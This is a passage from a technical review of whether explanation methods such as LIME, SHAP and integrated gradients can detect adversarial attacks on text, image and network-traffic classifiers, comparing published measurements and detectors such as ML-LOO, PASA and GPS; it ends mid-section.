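Ralinirina and colleagues found that the score for XGBoost stayed at about 0.62 with both SHAP and LIME, whether they removed 3, 5, 10, 41 or 82 of the 83 features. They attribute this to overconfidence, which they say makes the prediction shift by a similar fraction whatever is removed.

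The audit describes a score near 1 as a sign that removing the features shifts the prediction noticeably, but the formula gives 1 when the prediction doesn't change at all. A score of 0.62 therefore means an average change of 38%, and the neural network's 0.98 means that removing LIME's top three features hardly changed the prediction. That is a bad sign for the explanation, though the audit treats it as a good one. If removing three features changes the prediction as much as removing 82, the top three may account for the whole effect, which would make the explanation excellent, or any three features might have done the same. A comparison with randomly chosen features, like the one in *ICE*, would help to tell these cases apart.

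The audit also shows how a useless explanation can look stable. For some inputs, SHAP gave every XGBoost feature an importance of zero. The audit adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which turns these zeros into equal importance for every feature. If the noisy input also gets all zeros, the explanation doesn't change and counts as perfectly stable. XGBoost with SHAP had the highest stability score of all the original models, 0.978.

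### Honest mistakes also rest on the wrong words

A model can rely on the wrong words even when nobody has tampered with the input. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained RoBERTa to recognise toxic comments and examined its errors with SHAP. When the model called an acceptable comment toxic, the explanation often centred on a single trigger, such as a swear word or a political term. When it missed a toxic comment, no word had much weight. These patterns come from selected examples rather than a count, but the first resembles the effect of an inserted trigger and the second that of a disguised keyword.

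Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, had the language model DeepSeek-R1 classify about 102,000 texts and explain each answer in writing. He also trained logistic regressions to find the five words in each text that most supported a class and the five that most opposed it. He then counted how many of each the explanations mentioned.

| Texts | Supporting words mentioned, correct / wrong answers | Opposing words mentioned, correct / wrong answers |
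|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia entries | 52% / 30% | 12% / 21% |
| News | 53% / 47% | 15% / 25% |
| Film reviews | 28% / 21% | 13% / 20% |

Explanations of wrong answers contain more opposing words on all three sets. This may be partly due to the design, because the logistic regression's predicted class seems to decide which words count as supporting. When the regression is right and DeepSeek-R1 is wrong, an explanation of the wrong label will naturally contain opposing words. The explanations are also written text, so they may not match what LIME would find.

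Patil's deletion test bears more directly on detectors. Compared with removing random words, removing the opposing words from the news texts corrected 270 answers and spoiled 98. Nobody had attacked these texts, yet deleting a few misleading words changed the answer. The rule suggested for Case B of the toy example, which flags a message if deleting one word changes its class, could therefore flag mistakes like these.

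In *I know myself better, but not really greatly* (2025), a study of language models that judge whether a text is machine-written, annotators found explanations that cited inaccurate features even when the model's answer was correct.

### How many flags are right

These sources of variation all add to the false positive rate, and the earlier example of ten attacks among 10,000 messages showed how false alarms can swamp the correct flags. Let a be the share of adversarial inputs, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is

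$$\text{precision} = \frac{aD}{aD + (1-a)F}$$

Suppose 1% of 10,000 messages are adversarial, and the detector catches 90% of them with a false positive rate of 10%. It flags 90 of the 100 adversarial messages and 990 of the 9,900 ordinary ones. Only 90 of the 1,080 flags are correct, or about 8%. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

A second check with the same rates would raise the share to 45% if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. But surrogate fit and feature agreement are both computed from the same set of perturbed copies, and a legitimate message with an unusual word may fail both checks. Running LIME again with new copies removes only the false alarms caused by sampling.

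Even a detector that recognised every prediction made for the wrong reasons would struggle to pick out attacks. Dhara and Sheth's classifier got 238 of 4,000 ordinary comments wrong, about 6%. At that rate, it would misclassify about 589 of 9,900 ordinary messages. If the detector flagged all of these and all 100 attacks, and nothing else, about 15% of its flags would be attacks. The other flags would help a moderator correct errors, but they would not be evidence that someone had altered the text.

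## Measurements of explanations before and after an attack

A score can be used to detect an attack only if the attack changes it more than ordinary variation does, and in a direction the designer knows in advance. Four studies have scored explanations on both clean and attacked inputs. In the one study of text, deletion fidelity usually rose under attack. The other three, on network traffic and web addresses, compared each attacked input's explanation with that of its clean version and found changes ranging from slight to nearly complete. None of the studies measured surrogate fit.

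### Masking the important words

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) took the material for *Robust Infidelity* from TCAB, a benchmark of text datasets, BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on each dataset, and successful attacks on those classifiers. They used film reviews, tweets about climate change, and two sets of online comments labelled for toxicity, one from Wikipedia and one called Civil Comments. They used four attacks. DeepWordBug misspells words; TextFooler and Genetic replace words with near-synonyms; and HotFlip uses the classifier's gradients to choose its substitutions.

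The explanations came from integrated gradients instead of LIME. For each text, the researchers replaced the highest-scoring token with the classifier's placeholder for unknown words, ran the classifier again, and continued down the ranking until the predicted class changed. If text i has n_i tokens and its class changes after C_i of them, the score over K texts is

$$\text{Fidelity} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{C_i}{n_i}$$

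This is a form of deletion fidelity that, unlike comprehensiveness, depends on how soon the label changes. A text whose label never changes scores 0. The results, in percent, were:

| Classifier and texts | Clean | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | Genetic | HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 49.1 | 69.0 | 87.9 | 79.8 | 77.1 |
| BERT, Wikipedia | 30.4 | 70.3 | 74.1 | 78.9 | 79.3 |
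| BERT, Civil Comments | 10.3 | 18.8 | 34.1 | 31.8 | 47.3 |
| BERT, climate tweets | 67.8 | 81.8 | 80.6 | 87.1 | 86.6 |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 45.5 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 56.7 | 57.6 |
| RoBERTa, Wikipedia | 11.8 | 42.3 | 53.3 | 51.1 | 53.5 |
| RoBERTa, Civil Comments | 5.0 | 13.5 | 19.2 | 20.1 | 20.5 |
| RoBERTa, climate tweets | 72.2 | 55.2 | 73.1 | 51.9 | 47.9 |

The attacked texts scored higher than the clean ones in 29 of the 32 comparisons, although one of the 29 is nearly a tie. On Wikipedia comments, for example, the BERT classifier changed its prediction for a clean text only after 70% of the tokens were removed, but after 26% were removed if TextFooler had altered the text. Each figure comes from at most about 200 texts, so a difference of a few points means little, but most of these differences are much larger.

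Crothers and colleagues attribute the rise to how the attacks work. An attacker tries to change the label with as few alterations as possible, so the few altered words strongly influence the prediction. The explanation ranks them near the top, the procedure masks them first, and the prediction returns to its original class. (Deleting the disguised word in Case B of the toy example had the same effect.) The researchers add that this holds only if the attacker hasn't also targeted the explanation.

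The suspicion score described earlier flags low deletion fidelity, so it would usually rate these attacks as less suspicious than ordinary text. An operator could flag high fidelity instead, but this has two problems.

A high score may only mean that the text is close to the decision boundary. An attack that makes as few changes as possible tends to stop just past the boundary, where masking a few words will change the class of any text, including an honest message that the classifier is unsure about. The table compares attacked texts with ordinary texts of all kinds, so it can't separate the effect of the altered words from the effect of being near the boundary. Comparing attacked texts with clean texts that the classifier labels with equal confidence would separate the two.

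The other problem is that fidelity on clean text differs so much between classifiers, as it did in the audit of food security data. BERT's score on clean climate tweets, 67.8, is higher than its score on Civil Comments under any of the four attacks. On the same Wikipedia comments, BERT and RoBERTa had nearly equal F1 scores (90.3 and 90.7), but their clean fidelity was 30.4 and 11.8. Crothers and colleagues conclude that the measure can compare explanations of one classifier but cannot rank classifiers by how interpretable they are. They suggest calling it "sensitivity to iterative masking".

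### Texts that never change class

The averages combine two very different groups of texts. On clean Civil Comments, 88% of the texts under BERT and 94% under RoBERTa never changed class, however many tokens the researchers masked. These texts all scored 0. The other 6% under RoBERTa must have averaged about 83 to produce an overall score of 5.0.

For the attacked versions of these comments, RoBERTa's scores lie between 13.5 and 20.5. If those that change class also average about 83, then 16% to 25% of attacked texts ever change class. A rule that flags texts whose label flips when a few words are masked would miss most of the attacks on this classifier.

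An example from the paper suggests why masking can fail. A BERT classifier labels a report about a recall vote in Venezuela "world news", and replacing "vote" with "election" changes the label to "business news". Crothers and colleagues point out that masking "vote" in the original has the same effect, so masking resembles an attack. Masking "election" in the attacked text produces the same string as masking "vote" in the original, so the label stays "business news". The attack worked by removing "vote", as in Case A of the toy example, and masking cannot restore the word.

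The same thing may have happened with the climate tweets, where RoBERTa's score fell under three of the four attacks. RoBERTa had the highest clean score of the eight classifiers, which suggests that it already relied on a few important words. Crothers and colleagues suggest that the attacks interfered with those words and left the importance spread more evenly over the rest.

The misspelling attack, DeepWordBug, produced the lowest attacked score for five of the eight classifiers. Misspelling a word often destroys evidence without putting anything influential in its place, which would explain this, though the attacks also differ in other ways. (A later section covers character changes in phishing emails.)

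### What masking does to the classifier

A label can also fail to change because the classifier behaves oddly on masked text. In one positive film review, the explanation ranks "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest. Masking all three lowers the probability of "positive" from 99.1% to 71.7%, but masking more words raises it again, to 94.8% when only the word "words" is left. The top-ranked words are sensible, but the score is 0 because the label never changed.

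Crothers and colleagues traced this to the classifiers' internal representations. They averaged the second-to-last layer's activations for each text and found that masking moved these averages away from those of the unmasked data. Film reviews average 12 tokens, and masking two put a text far outside the range seen in training. Wikipedia comments average 97 tokens, so each masked token matters less, but changing the label also requires masking many more.

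About 91% of the comments in the Wikipedia dataset are not toxic, and deleting words from a harmless comment should not make it toxic. As expected, 86% of RoBERTa's labels never changed. Only 9% of BERT's never changed, so BERT apparently called most of the harmless comments toxic once enough placeholders had replaced their words. In a filter built on BERT, masking enough words would eventually make almost every message look suspicious. This probably contributes to the rise under attack, but it can't account for all of it, because the attacked comments changed class much earlier than the clean ones.

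### Classifiers trained on attacks

Operators often respond to attacks with adversarial training, which adds altered texts to the training data. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) found that explanations of BERT and RoBERTa were more faithful after adversarial training than after ordinary training, though the margins were smaller for RoBERTa. The paper ran LIME, with 1,000 copies per example, on 1,000 test examples from each of three sentiment datasets. It then deleted the top one to ten words and scored faithfulness as the average fall in the classifier's confidence. RoBERTa's scores were far below BERT's, and the paper suggested that RoBERTa might be less interpretable.

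Crothers and colleagues studied the same question on a larger scale. They trained 32 new classifiers, one for each combination of dataset, model and attack, on equal parts of original and attacked texts. On clean film reviews the scores hardly changed, and BERT's were between 45.4 and 49.9, compared with 49.1 before. On clean Civil Comments the scores rose sharply, from 5.0 to between 60.3 and 86.9 for RoBERTa. This study's explainer and attacks differed from the earlier paper's, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but the improvement is clearly not general.

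Adversarial training also weakens the main finding that attacked texts score higher than clean ones. This held for 21 of the 32 retrained classifiers, down from 29 of 32 comparisons before retraining. For RoBERTa on Civil Comments, the order reversed under all four attacks. Training on HotFlip examples produced the most extreme reversal, changing the scores from 5.0 on clean comments and 20.5 on attacked ones to 86.9 and 1.0.

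The attacks targeted the original classifiers, so the retrained versions may label many of these attacked texts correctly, and this is not a clean test of successful evasion. It does show that retraining can move the normal level of the score from one end of the scale to the other. A threshold set before retraining would then flag nearly everything or nothing, and even the direction of the score might be wrong.

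### Attributions that move while the prediction holds

The security studies ask whether the explanation stays the same, which deletion fidelity does not measure. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked a random forest and XGBoost on four cybersecurity datasets, one of them a table of 10,000 web addresses described by 48 features. (They also attacked a small neural network on two of the datasets.) Their Robustness Index is the classifier's average accuracy as the attack strength ε rises from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. Their Explainability Stability Index, or ESI, uses the drift D̄(ε), the average absolute change in a feature's SHAP value between the clean and the attacked input:

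$$\text{ESI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{max}}\frac{\bar D(\varepsilon)}{\bar D(\varepsilon_{max})}\,d\varepsilon$$

The ZOO attack on the phishing addresses had almost no effect on XGBoost's predictions, with a Robustness Index of 0.980 against a clean accuracy of 0.981. But XGBoost's ESI was only 0.111, compared with 0.287 for the random forest.

ZOO estimates how the output responds to each feature by changing the features slightly. XGBoost's output is constant between the thresholds of its trees, so most of these estimates are zero and ZOO makes more or less random changes. Square Attack, which searches at random and doesn't need such estimates, cut the index to 0.362, so the classifier is not robust. The ZOO inputs are in effect ordinary inputs with a little noise. The classifier labeled them correctly, but their explanations still changed, so a detector that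 reacts to changed explanations would raise false alarms on inputs like these.

The ESI doesn't show how large the change was, because it divides the drift by its own maximum. If the drift grows linearly with attack strength, the ESI is 0.5 whether the SHAP values have moved a lot or hardly at all. If the drift reaches its full size at the weakest of the nine non-zero strengths tested, the ESI is 0.056, the lowest possible value if drift never shrinks as the attack gets stronger. XGBoost scored 0.056 on one dataset, HIKARI-2021. A low ESI therefore means that the weakest attack moved the explanation about as much as the strongest.

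Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge that the measure is relative, and in one of their results it favored the model whose explanations changed more. Under Square Attack on HIKARI-2021, XGBoost's SHAP values moved by 0.063 to 0.101 per feature and the random forest's by 0.008 to 0.010, but XGBoost got the better ESI (0.176 against 0.093) because its drift built up more gradually. The raw figures are also hard to compare, since the SHAP values are in log-odds for XGBoost and in probabilities for the random forest. When Rajhans and Khawarev repeated the ZOO experiments with five random seeds, the random forest beat XGBoost with all five seeds on only one dataset.

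Explanations of text classifiers can also drift while the prediction stays the same. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022) describes word substitutions that leave the classifier's confidence in the correct class intact but significantly change the explanation. Unlike ZOO's noise, those substitutions were chosen to disturb the explanation.

Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*, trained two recurrent neural networks to sort network traffic into ten classes. They attacked the networks with small input changes along the gradient, which cut accuracy from 96% to 61% and 51%. The overlap between SHAP's top features for the clean and attacked versions of an input was mostly between 0.0 and 0.4.

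They also split the attacked inputs by whether the prediction had changed. In both networks, explanations tended to drift more for inputs whose prediction changed, but the two groups overlapped, and some explanations drifted a long way even when the prediction stayed the same. Some of the drift may be sampling noise, because each explanation used only 100 altered copies of an input that combined five consecutive traffic records, and the comparison did not measure how much two explanations of the same clean input differ.

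### LIME's stable list

LIME appears in only one of the before-and-after comparisons. *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) used traffic data from internet-connected devices such as cameras and thermostats, and an attack called DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that moves an input across the decision boundary. For 100 inputs from each dataset, the study compared the top ten features before and after the attack:

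| Dataset | Overlap, SHAP | Overlap, LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoT | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| N-BaIoT | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| BoT-IoT | 0.45 | 0.85 |

LIME's list was more stable on all three datasets, and the differences were statistically significant. This stability is a weakness for a detector, although the study treats it as a strength. If two top-ten lists share 85% of their features, their agreement with any fixed reference list can differ by at most 0.15. On BoT-IoT, checking LIME's top features against a list of expected ones would therefore hardly reveal the attack.

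The overlaps are not comparable between datasets. Two random lists of ten features overlap by 9% on average when drawn from 115 features, as in N-BaIoT, but by half when drawn from 20. The attack also rarely changed the predicted class on Edge-IIoT, so the high overlaps there come mostly from inputs on which the attack failed.

On BoT-IoT, however, LIME largely kept its top ten features even when the predicted class changed. The likely reason is how LIME handles tables. By default, its software sorts each number into one of four ranges taken from the training data and measures the effect of moving a value out of its range. DeepFool's changes are tiny, so most values stay in the same range and LIME generates nearly the same altered copies of the input. If the study used this default, the stability is weak evidence about text, where changing one letter produces a new word.

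The study also added an invented, irrelevant feature to the training data. After the attack, LIME's explanations gave it a prominent place on all three datasets, while SHAP's kept more of the original features. This suggests that LIME includes more spurious features, but the evidence consists of individual explanations, and the study does not report checking whether the classifier ignored the invented feature. A network can learn a small weight for pure noise, and a minimal attack may exploit that weight, in which case LIME would have been right to list the feature. Bastings and colleagues avoided this problem by first confirming which planted words their classifiers used.

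A third test, which the study calls completeness, counted how often DeepFool altered at least one of the top features in the clean explanation. SHAP did better on this test. By the study's definition, though, scaling DeepFool's change to any strength above zero alters the same features, so the gradual curves the study reports must depend on an additional cut-off for what counts as altered.

### Surrogate fit

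The closest measurement of surrogate fit is in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018), which does not involve attacks. It measured how well LIME's surrogate matched a classifier within a small radius of each point in an artificial dataset of two interlocking half-moons. The fit was poor where the nearby decision boundary differed from the overall one, because LIME drew its altered copies of the point from too wide an area.

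A successful attack leaves an input near some part of the boundary. LIME's fit close to the input could worsen if the boundary there is an irregular corner, or improve if it is a smooth stretch, as the earlier discussion of S-shaped probability curves suggested. Whether the fit worsens or improves for text remains an open question, and the answer may differ between attacks on the same classifier.

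### Definitions, attacks and data

| Study | What it measures | Explainer | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crothers and colleagues | Deletion fidelity | Integrated gradients | Higher in 29 of 32 comparisons |
| Rajhans and Khawarev | Drift from the clean explanation, relative to its maximum | SHAP | Drift starts at small attack strengths, even when predictions hold |
| Maseno and colleagues | Overlap with the clean explanation | SHAP | Overlap mostly 0.0 to 0.4 |
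| *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* | Overlap with the clean explanation | LIME and SHAP | Overlap 0.43 to 0.85 for LIME, 0.32 to 0.80 for SHAP |

Most of the apparent conflict comes from differing definitions. Deletion fidelity measures whether the listed words drive the current prediction, while overlap measures how closely the list matches the one from before the attack. When an attack inserts one decisive word, a faithful explanation will list that word, so deletion fidelity rises and overlap falls. The last three rows are closest to feature agreement, but their reference is the clean explanation, which a deployed filter doesn't have.

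The studies also use different standards for a good result. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* proposes a test in which a faithful explainer's output must change when an attack changes the model's behaviour. By that standard, LIME's unchanged list on BoT-IoT is a failure wherever the predicted class changed, although the traffic study counts it as robustness. The first standard is more convincing for successful attacks, because a change in the predicted class means that something in the basis for the prediction must have changed too. Stability is the better standard for ZOO's harmless noise.

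Every result in the first row uses the same measure and explainer, so definitions can't explain why the results differ. The kind of attack seems to matter most. Deletion exposes a word that pushes the classifier towards the wrong class, but not a word whose evidence has disappeared. How visible the effect is also depends on the data and the classifier. For RoBERTa on Civil Comments, nine out of ten labels never change under masking, so most attacked texts get the same score of 0 as most clean ones.

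## Trials of detectors built on explanations

Most of the explanation-based detectors that researchers have tested measure some property of the explanation other than fidelity, such as how widely the importance scores spread. Several train a second classifier on examples of attacks, so their results depend partly on which attacks were in the training data. Much of the early work used images, where an attack can change every pixel slightly.

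### Masking the most important pixels

*Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2019) describes the image detector closest to deletion fidelity. The detector scores each pixel with integrated gradients, blacks out the pixels with the highest positive scores, and flags the image if the predicted class changes. It needs no examples of attacks.

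The detector was tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (photographs) with four standard attacks. FGSM changes all pixels in a single step along the gradient, and PGD takes many smaller steps. C&W (Carlini and Wagner) and DeepFool both search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The table shows how many images changed class after masking.

| Images | MNIST, top 20% masked | ImageNet, top 0.4% masked |
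|---|---|---|
| Clean | 19% | 33% |
| FGSM | 72% | 71% to 76% |
| PGD | 68% | 71% |
| DeepFool | 67% | 95% |
| C&W | 53% | 97% |

Jha and colleagues conclude that clean images are robust to this masking and adversarial ones are not. But the first row is in effect the false positive rate, and a rule that flags a third of ordinary photographs is unusable as a filter. If one image in a hundred were adversarial, fewer than 3% of the flagged images would be adversarial, even for C&W. Jha and colleagues didn't compare the rule with any other detector.

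Still, attacked inputs changed class sooner under masking, as Crothers and colleagues also found for text. On ImageNet, the two attacks that make the smallest possible change were the easiest to undo, as expected of images just past the decision boundary. But on MNIST, C&W was the hardest to undo, so distance to the boundary can't fully explain how easily an attack is undone.

The rule did best against stickers. One attack pastes a picture of a banana or a toaster onto the photograph, and another pastes a small baseball, so that the classifier labels the photograph as the pasted object. Masking 0.4% of the pixels changed the class of 98% to 99.7% of these images, because most of the high-scoring pixels lay inside the sticker. Like the disguised word in Case B of the toy example, a sticker is a single added element that causes the wrong label.

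Jha and colleagues also prove that if masking some of the top pixels changes the class, masking all of them does too, so a single check is enough. The proof assumes that every pixel with a positive score always adds evidence for the predicted class. This assumption can fail for text classifiers, as the film review with the word "beautiful" showed, so a filter for text would have to check the intermediate steps as well.

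### The spread of importance scores

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, start from a simpler kind of explanation called leave-one-out. The importance of pixel i is the drop in the predicted class's probability when that pixel alone is set to zero:

$$\phi(x)_i = f(x)_c - f(x_{(i)})_c$$

Here c is the predicted class and x₍ᵢ₎ is the image without pixel i. This is the comprehensiveness score for a single feature. They noticed that these values spread more widely for adversarial images than for clean ones, and measured the spread by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. A threshold on this range is about as simple as a fidelity threshold and doesn't need examples of attacks either. They conjecture that the threshold works because attacks push images into regions where the classifier's output is unstable.

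The simple version fails when the classifier is very confident in the wrong class. Yang and colleagues therefore also computed leave-one-out scores for neurons in the network's inner layers, where they expected traces of uncertainty to remain. This version, ML-LOO, combines the spreads of all these neurons' scores into one decision with a logistic regression trained on 1,000 adversarial images and their 1,000 originals.

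Tests of ML-LOO used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (the CIFAR sets are small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and six attacks, and compared it with three detectors that examine the network's inner activations instead of its explanations. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet classifier, ML-LOO had an AUC of 0.995 against C&W and caught 86% of these attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 57% for the best rival. A high AUC did not always mean good detection at a low false positive rate. On CIFAR-100 with a different network, the AUC against C&W was 0.958, but ML-LOO caught only 7% of the attacks at the same false positive rate.

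One of their experiments addresses whether a score responds to the attack or only to the classifier's low confidence, a question the measurements on text left open. They tuned the C&W attack so that the classifier's confidence had a similar distribution on the adversarial images and the originals. Even when ML-LOO was trained on such images, its AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.840 and its detection rate at 5% false positives from 98% to 42%. The three rival detectors had AUCs of 0.62 to 0.65. So explanations did contain information beyond confidence, but much of the earlier success probably came from the difference in confidence between adversarial and original images.

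They also trained ML-LOO on C&W alone and tested it on other attacks. JSMA changes only a few pixels, and the Boundary attack uses nothing but the classifier's decisions. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Attack tested | AUC, trained on this attack | Caught at 5% false positives | AUC, trained on C&W only | Caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.994 | 96% | 0.992 | 96% |
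| Boundary | 0.997 | 99% | 0.994 | 97% |
| JSMA | 0.981 | 82% | 0.984 | 91% |
| FGSM | 0.997 | 99% | 0.796 | 14% |

Yang and colleagues present this as evidence that the detector carries over to unknown attacks, and it does for three of the four. DeepFool and Boundary minimise the same distance as C&W, so the detector's success against them is unsurprising. FGSM makes a cruder change, and the detector went from catching nearly all FGSM attacks to catching one in seven.

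### Signatures made of SHAP values

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, compute SHAP values for the neurons in the penultimate layer rather than for pixels, because they take these neurons to represent high-level features. Each neuron gets one value per class, so a network with 64 such neurons and ten classes yields a signature of 640 numbers for each image. A small neural network then learns to tell the signatures of normal images from those of adversarial ones.

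The detector looks for signatures that mix patterns from different classes. In the motivating example, an attack made the classifier label a photograph of a car as a cat. The photograph's signature kept two of the five distinctive rows that normal car images share and acquired part of a pattern typical of cats.

Fidel and colleagues trained the detector on about 19,500 normal and 10,100 adversarial images for CIFAR-10, and its AUC on new images was 0.966. On MNIST the AUC was 0.967. They then left one attack at a time out of the training data and tested on that attack alone. The AUC hardly changed, at 0.965 on CIFAR-10 and 0.973 on MNIST, and they report high detection rates for most attacks at a false positive rate of 5%.

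The result on unseen attacks looks stronger than ML-LOO's, but the comparison is not quite fair. The trial left out one combination of attack and distance measure at a time, so the same attack with another distance measure could remain in the training data. The paper also notes that PGD is a variation of BIM, another attack in the set, so training on either should help a detector recognize the other.

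Because the features in this kind of signature are unnamed neurons, the signature can't be compared with a list of reference keywords, and the detector gives an operator no readable reason for its verdict.

### Thresholds from clean images

Detectors trained on attacks need a supply of attacks. Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, tried to avoid this with a detector that sets its thresholds on clean inputs only. PASA adds random noise to an input x to get x′ and measures two changes:

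$$\delta_1 = \lVert Z(x') - Z(x) \rVert_1 \qquad \delta_2 = \lVert IG(x') - IG(x) \rVert_1$$

Z is the vector of the classifier's raw class scores (logits), IG is the vector of integrated gradients, and the double bars with subscript 1 denote the sum of absolute values. PASA thus measures how much the prediction and its explanation change when the input is slightly disturbed. For a network with a single layer, Bhusal and colleagues show that integrated gradients are proportional to the change in output, so an unstable prediction implies an unstable explanation.

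In one passage of the paper, PASA's final rule flags an input if either change violates its threshold, but in another it flags the input only if both do. With each threshold set at a 5% false positive rate, the first rule would flag between 5% and 10% of clean inputs and the second at most 5%.

A bigger problem is that the direction of the effect depends on the dataset. Adversarial images react more strongly to noise than clean ones on MNIST, but less strongly on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Bhusal and colleagues explain the weaker reaction by saying that these images lie far from the training data, where a little more noise makes no difference. A designer who had only clean images would not know which tail of the distribution to flag. Bhusal and colleagues also chose the noise level by trying several on a validation set that contained adversarial images. PASA therefore needs adversarial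 images to choose the tail and the noise level, though not to set the threshold.

The next table gives the average AUC over 14 combinations of attack and strength. "Spread threshold" is the simple version of the idea in ML-LOO, using integrated gradients instead of leave-one-out. MagNet is an older detector that doesn't use explanations. It tries to reconstruct the image with a network trained on clean data.

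| Data and classifier | PASA | Spread threshold | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

In the second column, a simple threshold on explanations works well on handwritten digits but is close to guessing on colour photographs and slightly worse than guessing on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues found that leave-one-out beat other explanation methods, so the original version might have done somewhat better here.

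PASA's averages also hide large differences between attacks. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet, at a nominal false positive rate of 5%, it caught 23% of FGSM attacks that changed each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. It caught 97% when the limit was 16 steps, so it missed more of the attacks that are harder for a person to see. Against attacks that keep the total change small instead of limiting the change to each pixel, its AUC on the same classifier was 0.59.

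On network traffic, the classifier separated attack traffic from normal traffic with 99% accuracy. PASA's AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 for five adversarial attacks, compared with 0.63 to 0.76 for the spread threshold. These adversarial attacks altered the numerical features directly, and Bhusal and colleagues warn that such values might not be possible in real traffic.

They also attacked their own detector. An adaptive attack that knew about both measures still fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier every time, and PASA's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.69. The attack took about 28 seconds per image instead of 0.065, which would deter few attackers with a specific target. (A similar fate befell AmI, an earlier explanation-based detector for face recognition.)

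In the tests of both PASA and ML-LOO, the classifier had labelled all the ordinary images correctly. Ordinary images that a classifier mislabels are often near its decision boundary, and a detector that reacts to unstable predictions may well flag them, so false positive rates in real use could be higher than the published ones.

### From images to words

SHAP values and masking are easier to apply to text than PASA's noise. *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations* (Huber, Kühn et al., 2022) adapted SHAP signatures to attacks that replace whole words. Its trained detector did better than the previous best on two benchmarks and needed relatively few training examples. In some cases it also worked on a new dataset without retraining. TextDefense (2025) is closer to the simple version of ML-LOO and flags texts by the dispersion of their word-importance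 scores.

There is less evidence for LIME itself. The abstract of the second version of a LIME study on Rotten Tomatoes and IMDB film reviews claims detection rates of 77% and 88%, but the abstract of another version makes no claim about detection. Such figures would also mean little without a false positive rate, since a detector that flags 88% of all texts at random catches, on average, 88% of the attacks.

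### Guided Perturbation Sensitivity

The most thoroughly tested text detector in this group is GPS, a four-step method that Tuck and Verma (2025) introduced in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*.

1. It ranks the words of the text by importance. The best-performing version uses the size of the gradient of the classifier's loss at each word, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted class's probability.
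2. It replaces each of the 20 top words with the placeholder "[MASK]", one at a time.
3. It measures how far each replacement moves the text's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the whole text. GPS takes the average of the classifier's final-layer values over all tokens.
4. It passes the importance and the sensitivity of every word, in their original order and with zeros for the words outside the top 20, to a small recurrent neural network (a BiLSTM) that labels the text as benign or adversarial.

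The sensitivity of word k is the cosine distance between the original embedding e and the embedding e_k with that word masked:

$$s_k = 1 - \frac{e \cdot e_k}{\lVert e \rVert \, \lVert e_k \rVert}$$

In the paper's example, an attack changes "awful" to "terrible" in the sentence "The film was severely awful." Masking "awful" in the original moves the embedding by 0.014, and masking "terrible" in the altered text moves it by 0.028. The neighbouring words "film" and "severely" score 0.010 and 0.012.

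GPS is related to deletion fidelity but differs in three ways. It measures movement in the embedding instead of the output probability, which could help with classifiers such as RoBERTa on Civil Comments, whose labels hardly ever change under masking. It masks words one at a time instead of together. It also has no rule that high or low values are suspicious, because its BiLSTM learns from labelled attacks what an adversarial sequence looks like. Unlike a plain threshold, GPS needs those labelled attacks and access to the classifier's internals. But it takes less compute than LIME, with about 21 forward passes and one backward pass per text for 20 masked words, compared with LIME's 5,000 queries.

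Tuck and Verma tested GPS on film reviews from IMDB, restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, and news articles in four categories from AG News. They used two classifiers, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and three attacks: TextFooler, which substitutes near-synonyms; DeepWordBug, which introduces misspellings; and BERT-Attack, which picks replacements that suit the context. For each of the 18 combinations of dataset, classifier and attack, they trained the detector on 4,000 texts, validated it on 1,000 and tested it on another 1,000. Half the texts were successful attacks.

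They compared three other ways of choosing words and two other detectors. TextShield is a group of four recurrent networks that work on gradient-based features. (Its code wasn't available, so they rebuilt it from the description.) The other detector measures how sharply the classifier's loss rises around the input. Averaged over the three datasets and two classifiers, the accuracies are:

| Attack | GPS, random words | GPS, attention | GPS, gradients | TextShield | Sharpness |
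|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 71% | 73% | 83% | 81% | 85% |
| TextFooler | 78% | 79% | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| DeepWordBug | 83% | 85% | 93% | 85% | 85% |

The abstract claims an accuracy of over 85%, which holds on average and for 13 of the 18 combinations of model, dataset and attack. The other five all involve BERT-Attack, and the lowest accuracy is 75.5%, for DeBERTa on film reviews. The sharpness detector was more accurate than GPS in four of the six BERT-Attack combinations.

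In all these tests the detector had trained on the same attack, dataset and classifier that it then faced.

### What GPS responds to

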